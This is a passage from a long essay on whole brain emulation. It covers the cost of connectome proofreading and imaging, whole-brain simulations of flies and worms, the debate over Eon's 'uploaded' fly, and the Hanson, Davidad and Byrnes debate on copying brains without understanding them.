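Neither approach has removed the bottleneck yet. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) still call proofreading the rate-limiting step. To train software to do it, they have released 716,485 decisions made by expert proofreaders on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly data.

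### What researchers have mapped

| Tissue | Neurons | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system (1986) | 302 | Complete, traced by hand |
| Female fly, brain (2024) | 139,255 | Complete |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord (2026) | 166,691 | Complete |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex (2025) | About 120,000 | About 1,700 neurons |
| Human, 1 mm³ of temporal cortex (2024) | About 16,000 | 104 neurons |

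Researchers have since mapped about ten worms, of both sexes and several ages. Several groups have imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish and are still proofreading the reconstructions.

The male fly's connectome is "complete" only in a qualified sense. Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reported 124 million connections, while International Business Times reported more than 300 million. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), explains the difference. Software detected 312 million connections, but only 40.1 per cent of them, about 125 million, had a proofread neuron at both ends. Most of the others lead to fragments that nobody has attached to a cell. Roughly 18 per cent of the detections are false, and the software missed about 19 per cent of the real connections.

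These gaps matter little where dozens of synapses join two neurons, because enough synapses remain on the map to show the link. A link that depends on one or two synapses could be missing entirely. Attaching the fragments is slow even for software. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) automatically joined 200,000 fragments to neurons, a task that would have taken a person four years. This raised the share of completed connections by 1.3 percentage points.

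The mouse and human samples are much less finished. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) reports 1,046,656 proofreading edits to the mouse sample by September 2024, yet only about 2 per cent of the neurons have been fully checked. The human sample, described in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024), took a year to image.

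A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, or 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so one cubic millimetre is about 0.00008 per cent of it. The same volume is 0.2 per cent of a mouse brain.

### The price of a mouse brain

The worm's connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent work on larval zebrafish has cost about $100 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues project about $1 by 2030, but they are extrapolating from a handful of projects on small animals. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so even at the zebrafish price its connectome would cost about $7 billion.

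The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, made a more detailed estimate in 2023. It budgeted $200 million to $300 million for running 20 electron microscopes for about five years, and another $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. The whole project would take up to 17 years. E11 Bio (2024), using the same estimate, put proofreading at more than 95 per cent of the total cost. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now projects that the project would cost about $100 million and take five years, using expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER.

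The proofreading part of that projection can be checked. Asimov Press puts PATHFINDER's speed at 67,200 cubic microns an hour. If this means an hour of a proofreader's time, the speed before the 84-fold improvement was 800 cubic microns an hour. Proofreading a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 625 million hours at the old speed and 7.4 million at the new one. At $10 an hour, the cost would fall from $6.3 billion, just under the bottom of Wellcome's range, to $74 million.

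That leaves $26 million for everything else, but Wellcome allowed at least $200 million for imaging alone. So the projection also requires light microscopes to do the imaging far more cheaply, or barcodes to cut the proofreading further. Nobody has combined the three methods on a large volume. PATHFINDER's result comes from electron microscopy, and the LICONN and PRISM studies covered only about 1/500,000 and 1/50,000 of a mouse brain. A first attempt could easily cost several times $100 million, which would still be cheap by 2023 standards.

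Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain at synaptic resolution. When the male fly paper came out in September 2026, the next targets were larval zebrafish and *Danionella*, a tiny fish, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Rubin hopes mapping a mouse brain will eventually take a team no bigger than the 50 people who worked on the fly.

### From a mouse to a human

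A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. At $100 million per mouse brain, a human connectome would cost $240 billion. At PATHFINDER's speed, proofreading it would take 18 billion hours, a year's work for about nine million people. Mapping a human connectome therefore depends on software that needs almost no human help.

Imaging is easier to estimate. The unit used here is the scope-year, the amount one microscope can image in a year of continuous work. A multi-beam electron microscope running at 200 million voxels a second records about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ voxels in a year. At 10 nanometres per voxel, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels, so one scope-year covers 6.3 cubic millimetres. LICONN imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours, a rate of 1.35 cubic millimetres per scope-year.

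| Method | Cubic millimetres per scope-year | Scope-years for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-beam electron microscopy | 6.3 | 190,000 |
| LICONN as demonstrated | 1.35 | 890,000 |
| LICONN preparation with fast optics (projected) | 75 | 16,000 |

The last row is based on the speed of ExA-SPIM, a microscope that illuminates expanded tissue with a thin sheet of light. It records voxels about 56 times faster than the LICONN set-up, but its resolution is too coarse for tracing every neuron. If engineers could keep that speed at LICONN's resolution, 16,000 microscopes could image a human brain in a year. At around $200,000 each, they would cost about $3 billion, which a large government programme could afford. But sharper lenses usually have a smaller field of view, so some of that speed may be lost. Imaging more proteins in further rounds would multiply the cost.

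Preparing the brain would itself be a large industrial job. Swelling it 16-fold in each direction multiplies its volume by about 4,000, so 1.2 litres of tissue would become roughly five cubic metres of fragile gel. Technicians would have to process the gel in many pieces and keep track of where each one came from.

At 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel, images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, depending on the brain's size. One byte per voxel would halve that. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for the world's total digital storage in 2025. Recording the images over a year would generate about 600 terabits a second. Existing compression methods can shrink such images 128-fold without harming the later tracing. That would reduce the total to around 20 exabytes, which the largest technology companies could plausibly store.

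The finished wiring diagram would take up about 2 petabytes, roughly a million times less than the raw images. Deleting the images after tracing would save a great deal of money, but it would be risky while nobody knows which details an emulation needs, because there would be no brain left to scan again.

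## From a wiring diagram to a working model

To run a connectome as a model, researchers have to supply a good deal of information that electron microscopes don't capture.

### What a connectome leaves out

A wiring diagram doesn't include the strength of each connection. Modellers usually assume that strength is proportional to the number of synapses, which is convenient but only roughly true. They also need to know how much input makes each neuron spike, and whether it spikes at all, since some neurons signal with smoothly varying voltages instead.

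A connectome also leaves out chemical signals that act outside synapses. Neuromodulators and neuropeptides (short chains of amino acids that neurons release) can affect cells that share no synapse with the neuron that released them, so the same wiring can behave differently in a hungry fly and a fed one. A connectome doesn't contain the rules by which neurons and synapses change over time, either.

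Existing fly connectomes omit gap junctions too, and a single missing one can disable a behaviour. When something looms over a fly, a large neuron called the giant fibre fires and the fly jumps. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a female fly's nervous system in which the giant fibre couldn't activate the motor neuron for the jump. The two neurons share only 13 chemical synapses, about half a per cent of the motor neuron's input, but in a living fly they are also joined by gap junctions. After the team added an electrical link by hand, equivalent to 208 synapses on each side, the motor neuron fired every time the giant fibre did.

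### Following one signal through a fly's brain

Much of the recent work on flies builds on a model by Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. It covers 127,400 neurons of a female fly's brain and treats them all as leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, a common kind of point neuron. Each has a voltage v and a quantity g that tracks its recent input:

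τₘ · dv/dt = (V₀ − v) + g

τₛ · dg/dt = −g

V₀ is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts. The voltage leaks back to rest with a time constant τₘ of 20 milliseconds, and the input g fades with a time constant τₛ of 5 milliseconds. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes, returns to −52 and can't respond for 2.2 milliseconds. Its spike reaches other neurons 1.8 milliseconds after it fires. If a target receives n synapses from the cell, the target's g rises by n × 0.275 millivolts, or falls by that amount if the cell is inhibitory.

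One spike through one synapse therefore raises the target's voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts at its peak. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so a resting neuron needs input from about 160 synapses at once to fire. Input can accumulate over time, so a cell that fires 100 times a second through about 50 synapses would hold its target near the threshold.

To simulate a drop of sugar on the tip of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, the modellers make the sugar-sensing neurons there fire at random, say 100 times a second. Those spikes raise g in the next layer of neurons, and the ones with enough synapses begin to fire. Some of these excite cells just upstream of the motor neurons, including one called Roundup, and those cells drive MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the first segment of the proboscis. Even when the sugar sensors fire 200 times a second, only 455 neurons in the whole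 brain respond. If bitter-sensing neurons fire as well, inhibitory cells lower g in the cells just upstream of MN9, and MN9 fires more slowly or stops.

Shiu and colleagues tuned only one number, the 0.275 millivolts, and they chose it so that sugar would drive MN9 strongly, so MN9's response to sugar doesn't test the model. But a single number can't determine which neurons carry the signal. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the correct connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 when the team shuffled them.

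The model includes about 91 per cent of the brain's neurons, which meets the looser of the two thresholds Zanichelli and colleagues have used for a "whole brain". But it falls short of what they call a minimal brain emulation, because its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons.

### How many predictions held

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 predictions with experiments on living flies, and 91 per cent were correct. Most of the comparisons came from one screen, in which the team genetically altered flies so that light would activate chosen neurons, then watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted that activating 11 of the 106 cell types would move it, and 10 did. Four of the other 95 also moved it, contrary to the model's predictions.

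That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95 per cent. But always predicting no movement would have scored 87 per cent, because so few cell types have any effect. The model found 10 of the 14 types that move the proboscis, with one false alarm, which is more informative than its overall accuracy. Without the screen, the model's accuracy was 84 per cent.

The best evidence comes from predictions that surprised people. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding except when the sugar was strong, and experiments confirmed both parts of the prediction. In a second example, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would strongly activate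 that neuron, whereas someone reading the connectome by eye would probably have expected both groups to do so.

The model's failures are also informative. Activating an inhibitory neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, probably because Phantom silences another inhibitory neuron. In the model, neurons without input never fire, so Phantom has nothing to silence. Another neuron, Usnea, matters for feeding in living flies but had almost no effect in the model. Further experiments suggested that it works through neuropeptides.

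### The worm's record

The worm *C. elegans* ought to be easier, since researchers have had its wiring diagram for 40 years. OpenWorm, an open-source project to simulate the whole animal, began in 2011 and is still unfinished.

BAAIWorm, which a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2024, is among the most detailed recent attempts. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) contrasts its biophysical detail with the simple neurons in Shiu's fly model. BAAIWorm models 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, each in several compartments with its own ion channels, and places them in a soft body with 96 muscles. The team had good electrical recordings from only a few cells and modelled the rest on those. The team then adjusted the connection strengths until the correlations between neurons' activity resembled those in living worms.

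The simulated worm wriggles towards food in a realistic zigzag, but the team also fitted the links between neurons and muscles to produce this kind of movement, so the zigzag is weaker evidence than it looks. BAAIWorm leaves out the worm's neuropeptides and more than half of its neurons, and it doesn't learn.

Those omissions matter. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton activated neurons one at a time in living worms and recorded how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The wiring predicted the responses poorly, partly because some signals travelled outside the synapses. Shiu and colleagues cite this result as a reason to expect their model to fail in circuits that rely heavily on such signals.

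The fly model has a better record partly because its tests were easier. Most of them checked whether a particular neuron would fire at all, in circuits that biologists had already studied closely. Nobody has made measurements like Randi's across a whole fly brain.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, said on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's announcement, as reproduced by Human Progress, described behaviours "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

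The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a loop with four steps:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. Shiu's brain model calculates how the rest of the brain responds over 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads a few output neurons and converts their activity into simple commands, such as "turn" or "groom".
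4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon chose a few by hand, using DNa01 and DNa02 for steering, oDN1 for forward speed and others for grooming. MN9 triggers eating.

Eon's fly has no nerve cord to turn such signals into steps. Instead, controllers from NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body, move its legs. These controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies.

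Eon acknowledged most of this. It compared the output neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let an observer predict the car's path without modelling the engine. It said it had set the links between brain and body somewhat arbitrarily, and it called the activity in the visual system "decorative" because it barely affected behaviour. It warned against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the result was not a "full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

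Other researchers objected to the word "upload". The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues mainly that a body with built-in walking and grooming hides the brain model's mistakes, because such a body can turn almost any signal, even random noise, into something that looks like a fly's behaviour. Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at Janelia, the research institute that led the mapping of the male fly, similarly told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly.

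The critics are right about the walking. A short script that made the body groom when dusty, eat when touching sugar and otherwise head for food could produce a very similar video. The evidence that the brain model captures something about feeding and grooming comes from the 2024 experiments, and the video adds little to it.

### Running a complete nervous system

Within months, other people had run connectomes that included the nerve cord. The release of the male fly's connectome prompted many hobby projects in September 2026, in which virtual flies parked cars and played video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the projects' source code and found that most of the demos he could check lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. One programmer trained a fly to play the shooting game Doom, but admitted in Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker*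 (2026) that he didn't think it had learned how to win.

In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) tested the male's complete nervous system much more carefully. He ran it and a female's in simulated bodies, using the same kind of neuron as Shiu, and labelled every part he had to add by hand.

| Behaviour | Result with the male fly's connectome |
|---|---|
| Extending the proboscis to sugar on its tip | Yes, in 5 of 5 runs |
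| Extending the proboscis to sugar under the feet | No, although living flies do |
| Resisting a push on a leg joint | Yes, with all 20 settings of artificial muscles and motors |
| Signalling take-off when something looms | Yes, in 16 of 16 runs under each of 12 conditions |
| Moving a leg rhythmically | Only with average firing rates in place of spikes |
| Standing up or walking on six legs | No |
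| Staying upright in flight | No; it tipped over within a quarter of a second |

The female connectome produced fewer of these behaviours and no take-off signal. Cell types are still missing from much of its left visual system, so some of the differences between the two flies come from incomplete data.

Muñoz Arias had to add a ready-made controller to make the fly walk, much as Eon had. He suggests that coordination may depend on a more accurate body, or on things his models lacked, such as true synaptic strengths, neuromodulators and gap junctions. Computing power isn't the obstacle at this scale, since *FPGAFly* (2026) describes running all 166,700 neurons on a single reconfigurable chip.

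The wiring seems to contain part of what walking requires. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, simulated the leg circuits of two male flies and compared them with rewired versions. Rhythm was a poor test, because many of the rewired networks were more rhythmic than the real ones. A better test was alternation, in which the muscles that straighten a leg relax when it bends. On a scale where 1 means perfect alternation, the circuits from the complete male connectome scored 0.31, and none of 40 rewired versions scored above 0.15. In the real wiring, neurons that excite one muscle group tend to inhibit the opposing group through an intermediate cell, an arrangement the rewired networks had lost.

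### Telling an emulation from a scripted fly

Comparing real wiring with shuffled wiring is a sensible start, but the result depends on how the model connects to the body. In Minnick and colleagues' simulation, the female fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in a set of arenas, and a fly with shuffled wiring reached 18 per cent. This is weaker evidence that the wiring can navigate than it seems, because a hand-written rule turned the fly according to which side smelled more strongly. The brain mainly contributed one number to that turn, which set whether the fly approached or avoided the smell and how sharply it turned.

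Muñoz Arias rebuilt the experiment. His intact fly reached an average of 22.8 of 32 sources, but only 1.9 when he switched off the rule, the same as a fly wandering at random. When he fixed the brain's number at 1, the shuffled network did about as well as the real one, reaching 22.9 sources compared with 23.5. Shuffling the wiring had therefore spoiled the number without affecting the rule. Minnick and colleagues had already seen a similar effect after removing the region that produces the number, and they acknowledged their results didn't show that the connectome computed the turn.

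The Carboncopies Foundation argues that researchers should judge an emulation by how closely its internal activity matches the animal's, rather than by its success at a task. A good test would put the model and living flies in a situation the builders hadn't prepared for. Researchers would silence the same neuron in both, then compare their movements and the activity of thousands of other neurons. A script has no neurons to silence, so it could not predict the effect. Networks with shuffled wiring, connected through the same interface, would have to do clearly worse.

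Flies differ from one another, so a fair test would be whether the model differs from a living fly no more than two living flies differ from each other. An emulation of one particular fly would have to match that fly better than it matches others, so researchers would have to record the fly's activity and habits before scanning it. Shiu's experiments applied part of this test to a few circuits, but no fly model has passed all of it.

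### Four timescales

Passing such a test for a few seconds would still leave most of a brain's history untested, because different processes matter over longer periods.

| Timescale | What changes | What current fly models include |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages and spikes | Yes, with simplified neurons |
| Seconds | Synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with heavy use; neuromodulators rise and fall | Almost nothing |
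| Minutes to hours | Lasting changes in synaptic strength | One rule at one class of synapse |
| Days or more | Neurons grow and lose synapses | Nothing |

A model with fixed synapses can still react and briefly remember things. In Shiu's model, a disturbance to a neuron's voltage shrinks to less than 1 per cent of its original size within a tenth of a second. Anything the network retains for longer has to persist as activity passing around loops of neurons. Real flies seem to keep track of their heading this way, and models with fixed synapses have reproduced it. An emulated person with fixed synapses might use the same mechanism to hold the beginning of a sentence in mind until its end.

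Once that activity dies down, nothing remains of it. The closest human case is Henry Molaison, who lost most of his hippocampus to surgery in 1953. He could hold a conversation but forgot it within minutes. He could still learn new physical skills with practice, because the rest of his brain could change. An emulation with no plasticity couldn't learn those skills.

In a living fly, an odour activates a small share of its Kenyon cells, a type of neuron. If dopamine signals something bad at the same time, the synapses from the active cells to certain output neurons weaken, and the fly learns to avoid the smell. Minnick and colleagues added this single update rule to their model and supplied the dopamine signal themselves. All 20 simulated flies reached the source of the odour before training, and all 20 turned away afterwards.

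But the simulated flies learned to avoid the odour even when it was absent during training. In living flies, 5 to 10 per cent of Kenyon cells respond to a smell. About two-thirds of the model's Kenyon cells fired whether or not there was a smell, because certain synapses near the start of the smell pathway were far too strong. The synapses of every active cell weakened, so the flies didn't link the punishment to any particular smell. After the team cut the strength of those overly strong synapses to 15 per cent, the simulated flies learned only when the smell and the punishment came together.

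So a correct rule for updating synapses can still produce the wrong changes if the faster firing activity it depends on is wrong. Firing errors that hardly affect a five-second test could alter which synapses change, and those changes would alter later firing. An emulated person would have to run for years without such errors accumulating.

### Why update rules are hard to measure

Measuring an update rule requires observing the same synapse at least twice, and a destructive scan records it only once. Researchers can scan a trained animal and an untrained one, but it is hard to separate the effects of training from ordinary differences between animals.

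Researchers therefore have to study living tissue to learn the rules by which synapses change. In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo made pairs of cultured rat neurons fire in a controlled order. The synapse strengthened if the sending cell fired up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakened if it fired shortly afterwards. Later experiments showed that the rule varies with the type of synapse and the neuromodulators present. Slower changes are harder to follow, although researchers can use microscopes to watch some synapses appear and disappear in a living mouse over weeks.

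Nobody could do this for every synapse in a brain. The practical plan is to measure the rules for each type of connection, then use the scan to identify each synapse's type. Builders may be able to copy these rules without understanding why they work, but someone still has to measure them. The male fly's 11,691 cell types could form 137 million different ordered pairs. Most of those pairs never connect, and many of the rest probably share rules, so there should be far fewer rules to measure, but nobody knows how many. Labelling proteins during the scan, as LICONN does, would help match synapses to rules measured elsewhere.

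Living human brain tissue comes mainly from operations for epilepsy and brain tumours. Surgeons often remove pieces of temporal cortex that researchers can keep alive in a dish for days. But surgeons almost never remove healthy tissue from the brainstem, which contains many of the neurons that release neuromodulators.

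## Whether a brain can be copied without being understood

The plan is to measure the rules for each type of component, then assemble the components according to a scan. This relies on the 2008 roadmap's claim that builders need little understanding of the whole brain. A computer can run a compiled program whose source code nobody has read, and an emulation might run a brain in the same way.

If a brain cannot be copied without being understood, builders will have to work out what its circuits compute before they can make an emulation work. That knowledge would include the algorithms by which people learn, which are most of what brain-like AGI requires. Anyone able to emulate a person could then also build brain-like AGI without scanning anybody. Much of the disagreement over which technology would come first depends on whether emulation requires this understanding.

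Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, describes how the software for an emulated brain would depend on whether its makers understood how the brain works. If they didn't, the software would be an enormous list of neurons, giving each one's properties and the type of synapse joining it to each of its neighbours. Software built with that understanding would look like an unusually complicated machine-learning program, with parts labelled "value function" or "prediction error" and one person's memories loaded as tables of numbers. Both versions need a human connectome, so people who disagree about the rest can still support the same scanning work.

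### Hanson's argument from signals

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in *The Age of Em* (2016) that copying a brain's parts would be enough. He reasoned that evolution shaped brains to reliably take in signals, change state and send out signals. He therefore expected the physical variables that carry signals to be far fewer than the others in the tissue and largely isolated from them, so that most of what happens inside a cell should rarely disturb its signals.

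Hanson adds that brain cells are small, obey ordinary chemistry and communicate mostly by spikes, which are easy to pick out. Researchers should therefore eventually learn to read a cell's signals and states from a detailed scan. Since the brain's signal processing is the sum of what its cells do, a computer that emulated every cell would emulate the whole brain, at a proportionally larger cost. Hanson allows up to a thousand years for learning how the cells work, so his argument supports the possibility of emulation but offers little basis for predicting when it will happen.

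His evidence is that artificial ears and eyes already work. A cochlear implant replaces some 3,500 inner hair cells with at most about two dozen electrodes, and many recipients can follow speech, so a lot of the biological detail is clearly dispensable there. But the designers knew that the cochlea sorts sounds by frequency along its length, and they built a device to do the same job rather than copying hair cells. Recipients also spend months learning to interpret the new signals. The implant is therefore better evidence that a part can be replaced once its function is understood than that it can be copied without being understood.

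### Davidad's plan

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, has a more specific plan, which he thought might produce human uploads before 2040 if money were unlimited. He defended it in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a written discussion with Anders Sandberg and others.

Like Hanson, Davidad thinks a scan can ignore most of the cell. People react within a few tenths of a second, and each reaction passes through many neurons in turn, so a single neuron must respond faster still. Chemicals can't spread far in that time. Molecules take roughly x²/2D to diffuse a distance x, where D is the rate at which they spread. If D is 0.3 square microns per millisecond, a plausible value for a small neurotransmitter, molecules cross a 20-nanometre synapse in less than a microsecond but need about 17 seconds to travel a tenth of a millimetre. Fast signals over longer distances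 must therefore be electrical, and cells maintain voltages only across membranes. He concludes that fast thought depends on membranes and synapses, not on gene regulation or the cell's internal skeleton.

He also thinks a scan would have to measure the density of dozens of kinds of protein in the membranes, as well as the membranes' shape, because these proteins determine how a neuron responds. He estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that the proteins would be a serious obstacle, and 30 per cent that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would be.

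To learn how a scan relates to activity, Davidad's team would grow organoids, small clusters of human neurons thin enough for a microscope to record every cell's activity. Technicians would then slice and scan the same organoid, and a machine-learning system would learn to predict the recorded activity from the scan. After enough organoids, researchers could apply the system to a scan of a human brain without knowing what any circuit in it was for. Davidad estimated that the imaging would take 600,000 microscopes ten years and cost $120 billion. At the speed LICONN has since demonstrated, about 90,000 microscopes could do it, not counting any extra rounds of protein staining.

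Several readers objected that the argument from speed covers only a few seconds of thought. One pointed out that a worm adjusts its response to temperature over several hours by making new proteins inside a neuron. A scan might still capture the state of a slow process at one instant, if its effects show up in the membranes, but it couldn't supply the rule for what happens next. Davidad accepted much of this and said that uploads made by any process he knew of probably couldn't form memories.

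### Byrnes's counterexamples

Byrnes thinks signals travel by many more routes than Hanson suggests. When young animals suckle, oxytocin neurons in their mother's hypothalamus fire together in a short burst every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of the hormone into her blood, which makes her release milk. Neither synapses nor electrical junctions link these cells, so a wiring diagram would not show that they act together.

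Gareth Leng's group and others spent decades working out how oxytocin neurons release the hormone in pulses during suckling. In the group's 2008 computer model, the neurons' dendrites, which normally receive signals, release oxytocin into the surrounding fluid. The oxytocin excites nearby cells, which release more, and the excitation spreads through the population. The dendrites also release endocannabinoids, which suppress the cells' incoming signals. A programmer who knew the circuit's purpose could replace all of this with an instruction to release a pulse every few minutes during suckling.

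Leng's group did eventually reproduce the bursts from the properties of individual cells, so the example shows that copying from the bottom up is slow, not that it is impossible. But these cells were unusually easy to reach, and the researchers knew exactly what behaviour they had to explain. Modellers of an entire brain would often have neither advantage.

Byrnes also gives the example of an animal that eats an unfamiliar food, feels sick hours later, and learns to avoid that food. The plasticity rule that Bi and Poo measured links spikes about 20 milliseconds apart, so something else must connect the taste to the sickness. Byrnes cites Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015), who studied neurons in the insular cortex, a region that processes taste. A new taste starts two chemical changes inside these neurons after 15 to 30 minutes. One fades after about three hours and the other after about eight.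 A nausea signal that arrives before they fade can presumably act on the neurons that still carry these changes.

In the roadmap's definition of emulation, a system's next state depends on its current state and inputs, and the chemical trace is part of the current state. An experimenter who recorded only the past few seconds of voltage would see the same cell respond differently to the same input and couldn't explain why. Emulated people could manage without taste aversion, but Byrnes suspects, without citing a study, that similar traces help with ordinary thinking, for instance by making an idea from three hours ago easier to recall than one from yesterday.

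His most general example is the metabotropic receptor. Some receptors are ion channels. When a neurotransmitter opens them, current flows within milliseconds, and modellers can describe the effect with a short equation. Metabotropic receptors instead activate proteins inside the cell, which set off a cascade of further reactions. Depending on the cell, the cascade might alter, over almost any timescale, how its synapses learn, which genes it uses or how much neuropeptide it makes. Davidad's scan could count these receptors because they sit in the membrane, but the count wouldn't show what the cascade does. Somebody would have to measure that in living cells of each type.

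Byrnes's other examples are:

- a synapse in the thalamus that joins three neurons, one of which sends its output through a dendrite;
- a circuit of about 30 neurons in the lobster's stomach system that researchers have studied for decades without fully explaining it;
- the failure to emulate the worm;
- neurons that store information in the cell nucleus;
- glial cells whose gene activity follows a daily cycle.

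Copying a brain without understanding it looks easier if brains build many kinds of circuit from a few kinds of part. Byrnes suspects there are about as many kinds of odd part as kinds of circuit. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that a few hundred cell types might be enough, and that modellers could recognise each type by its shape. A 2023 atlas of gene activity in the human brain sorted the cells into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. Modellers don't yet know which differences between cells affect behaviour, so they don't know how many types to use.

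### Finding out which details matter

When a model of a circuit behaves differently from the living one, the synapse strengths may be wrong, the scan may contain errors or the modellers may have overlooked a chemical signal. If they know that the circuit computes a prediction error, they can check whether the model computes one too. They can also replace a mechanism they can't measure with a simpler one that does the same job. Without knowing the circuit's purpose, they know only that the model and the circuit differ. Byrnes argues that they couldn't tell whether even a fairly good match was close enough, because that depends on what the rest of the brain does with the circuit's output.

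Sandberg proposed a test in the discussion of davidad's plan. Researchers would take an artificial network that performs a known computation, rewrite it as realistic neurons, fold it into a plausible three-dimensional shape and generate fake scans of it. They would then check whether their software could recover the original network from the scans. The test would expose mistakes in the software, but the fake tissue could contain only the biology its designers already knew about.

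A study of the fly's visual system suggests that a little knowledge of a circuit's function can help a lot in modeling it. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues built a network from the wiring of the fly's motion pathways. They didn't know the strengths of its synapses or the properties of its neurons, so they set these by training the network to detect motion. The network's activity then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The researchers had to know what the circuit was for, but they didn't need a full theory of how flies see motion.

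Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000 and founded the Carboncopies Foundation, thinks recordings can do part of this work. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), he criticised the 2008 roadmap for concentrating on structure and neglecting system identification. In system identification, an experimenter records the signals that enter and leave a small piece of tissue, then fits a function that predicts the outputs from the inputs. Modellers can check each piece separately without knowing its purpose, which partly answers Byrnes.

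Koene's model for this was Theodore Berger's work on an artificial hippocampus, which fits a Volterra series:

y(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(τ) x(t−τ) + ΣΣ k₂(τ₁,τ₂) x(t−τ₁) x(t−τ₂) + …

Here x is the incoming signal and y the outgoing one. The term k₁ gives the effect of an input τ steps ago, and k₂ gives the extra effect of two inputs together. In 2018 Robert Hampson, Berger and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus of epilepsy patients with patterns from such a model, and reported that the patients' scores on memory tests rose by about 35 per cent. This suggests that spike timing captures something important about the region, although helping a working hippocampus is easier than replacing one.

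With a window of 500 one-millisecond steps, k₁ has 500 values and k₂ has about 125,000. Modellers therefore keep the window short, far too short to cover an eight-hour chemical trace.

Koene suspected in 2014 that an emulation would mix levels of detail, modeling only spikes in most places and finer chemistry in some. He thought it would need a scan of every synapse and extensive recordings from living brains, but probably not a map of every protein. He discussed understanding and emulation again in a 2021 episode of the Brain Inspired podcast, *BI 103 Randal Koene and Ken Hayworth*. By Byrnes's account, Koene expects researchers to understand the brain's algorithms before they can emulate a whole brain, because studying the parts alone won't reveal everything that matters about them.

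### Training a network on recordings

Some researchers would skip most of the cell biology as well as the theory. They would record a brain's activity and train an artificial network until it produced the same outputs. AI engineers use a similar method, distillation, to make one network imitate another. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, a participant in a workshop on emulation sketches a version for mice. Cameras and sensors would record what a mouse did and sensed, and a network controlling a simulated mouse would learn to behave the same way. Another network would then learn to predict the first network's settings from a brain scan.

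The most impressive result so far covers part of the mouse's visual system. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice while the animals watched videos. Their network has four parts:

- a perspective module, which uses the position of the mouse's eye to work out what it sees;
- a modulation module, which takes in running speed and pupil size;
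- a core, which turns both into a large set of visual features;
- a readout, which predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of those features.

They trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, then froze it. For each new mouse, they fitted only the other three parts. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by the correlation a perfect model could reach given the noise.

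| Test | With the shared core | Trained on one mouse alone |
|---|---|---|
| Recording needed to pass 0.65 on new videos | Under 30 minutes | Over 60 minutes |
| Recording needed to pass 0.55 on drifting striped patches | 16 minutes | Over an hour |
| Score on new videos for the MICrONS mouse | 0.58 to 0.76 | 0.48 to 0.65 |

The model was not trained on striped patches, so it had learned more than the particular videos in its training set. For neurons that responded strongly to edges at one angle, its estimate of the preferred angle was typically within 4 degrees. A simple classifier using only the readout weights also identified a neuron's anatomical type 32 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent by chance.

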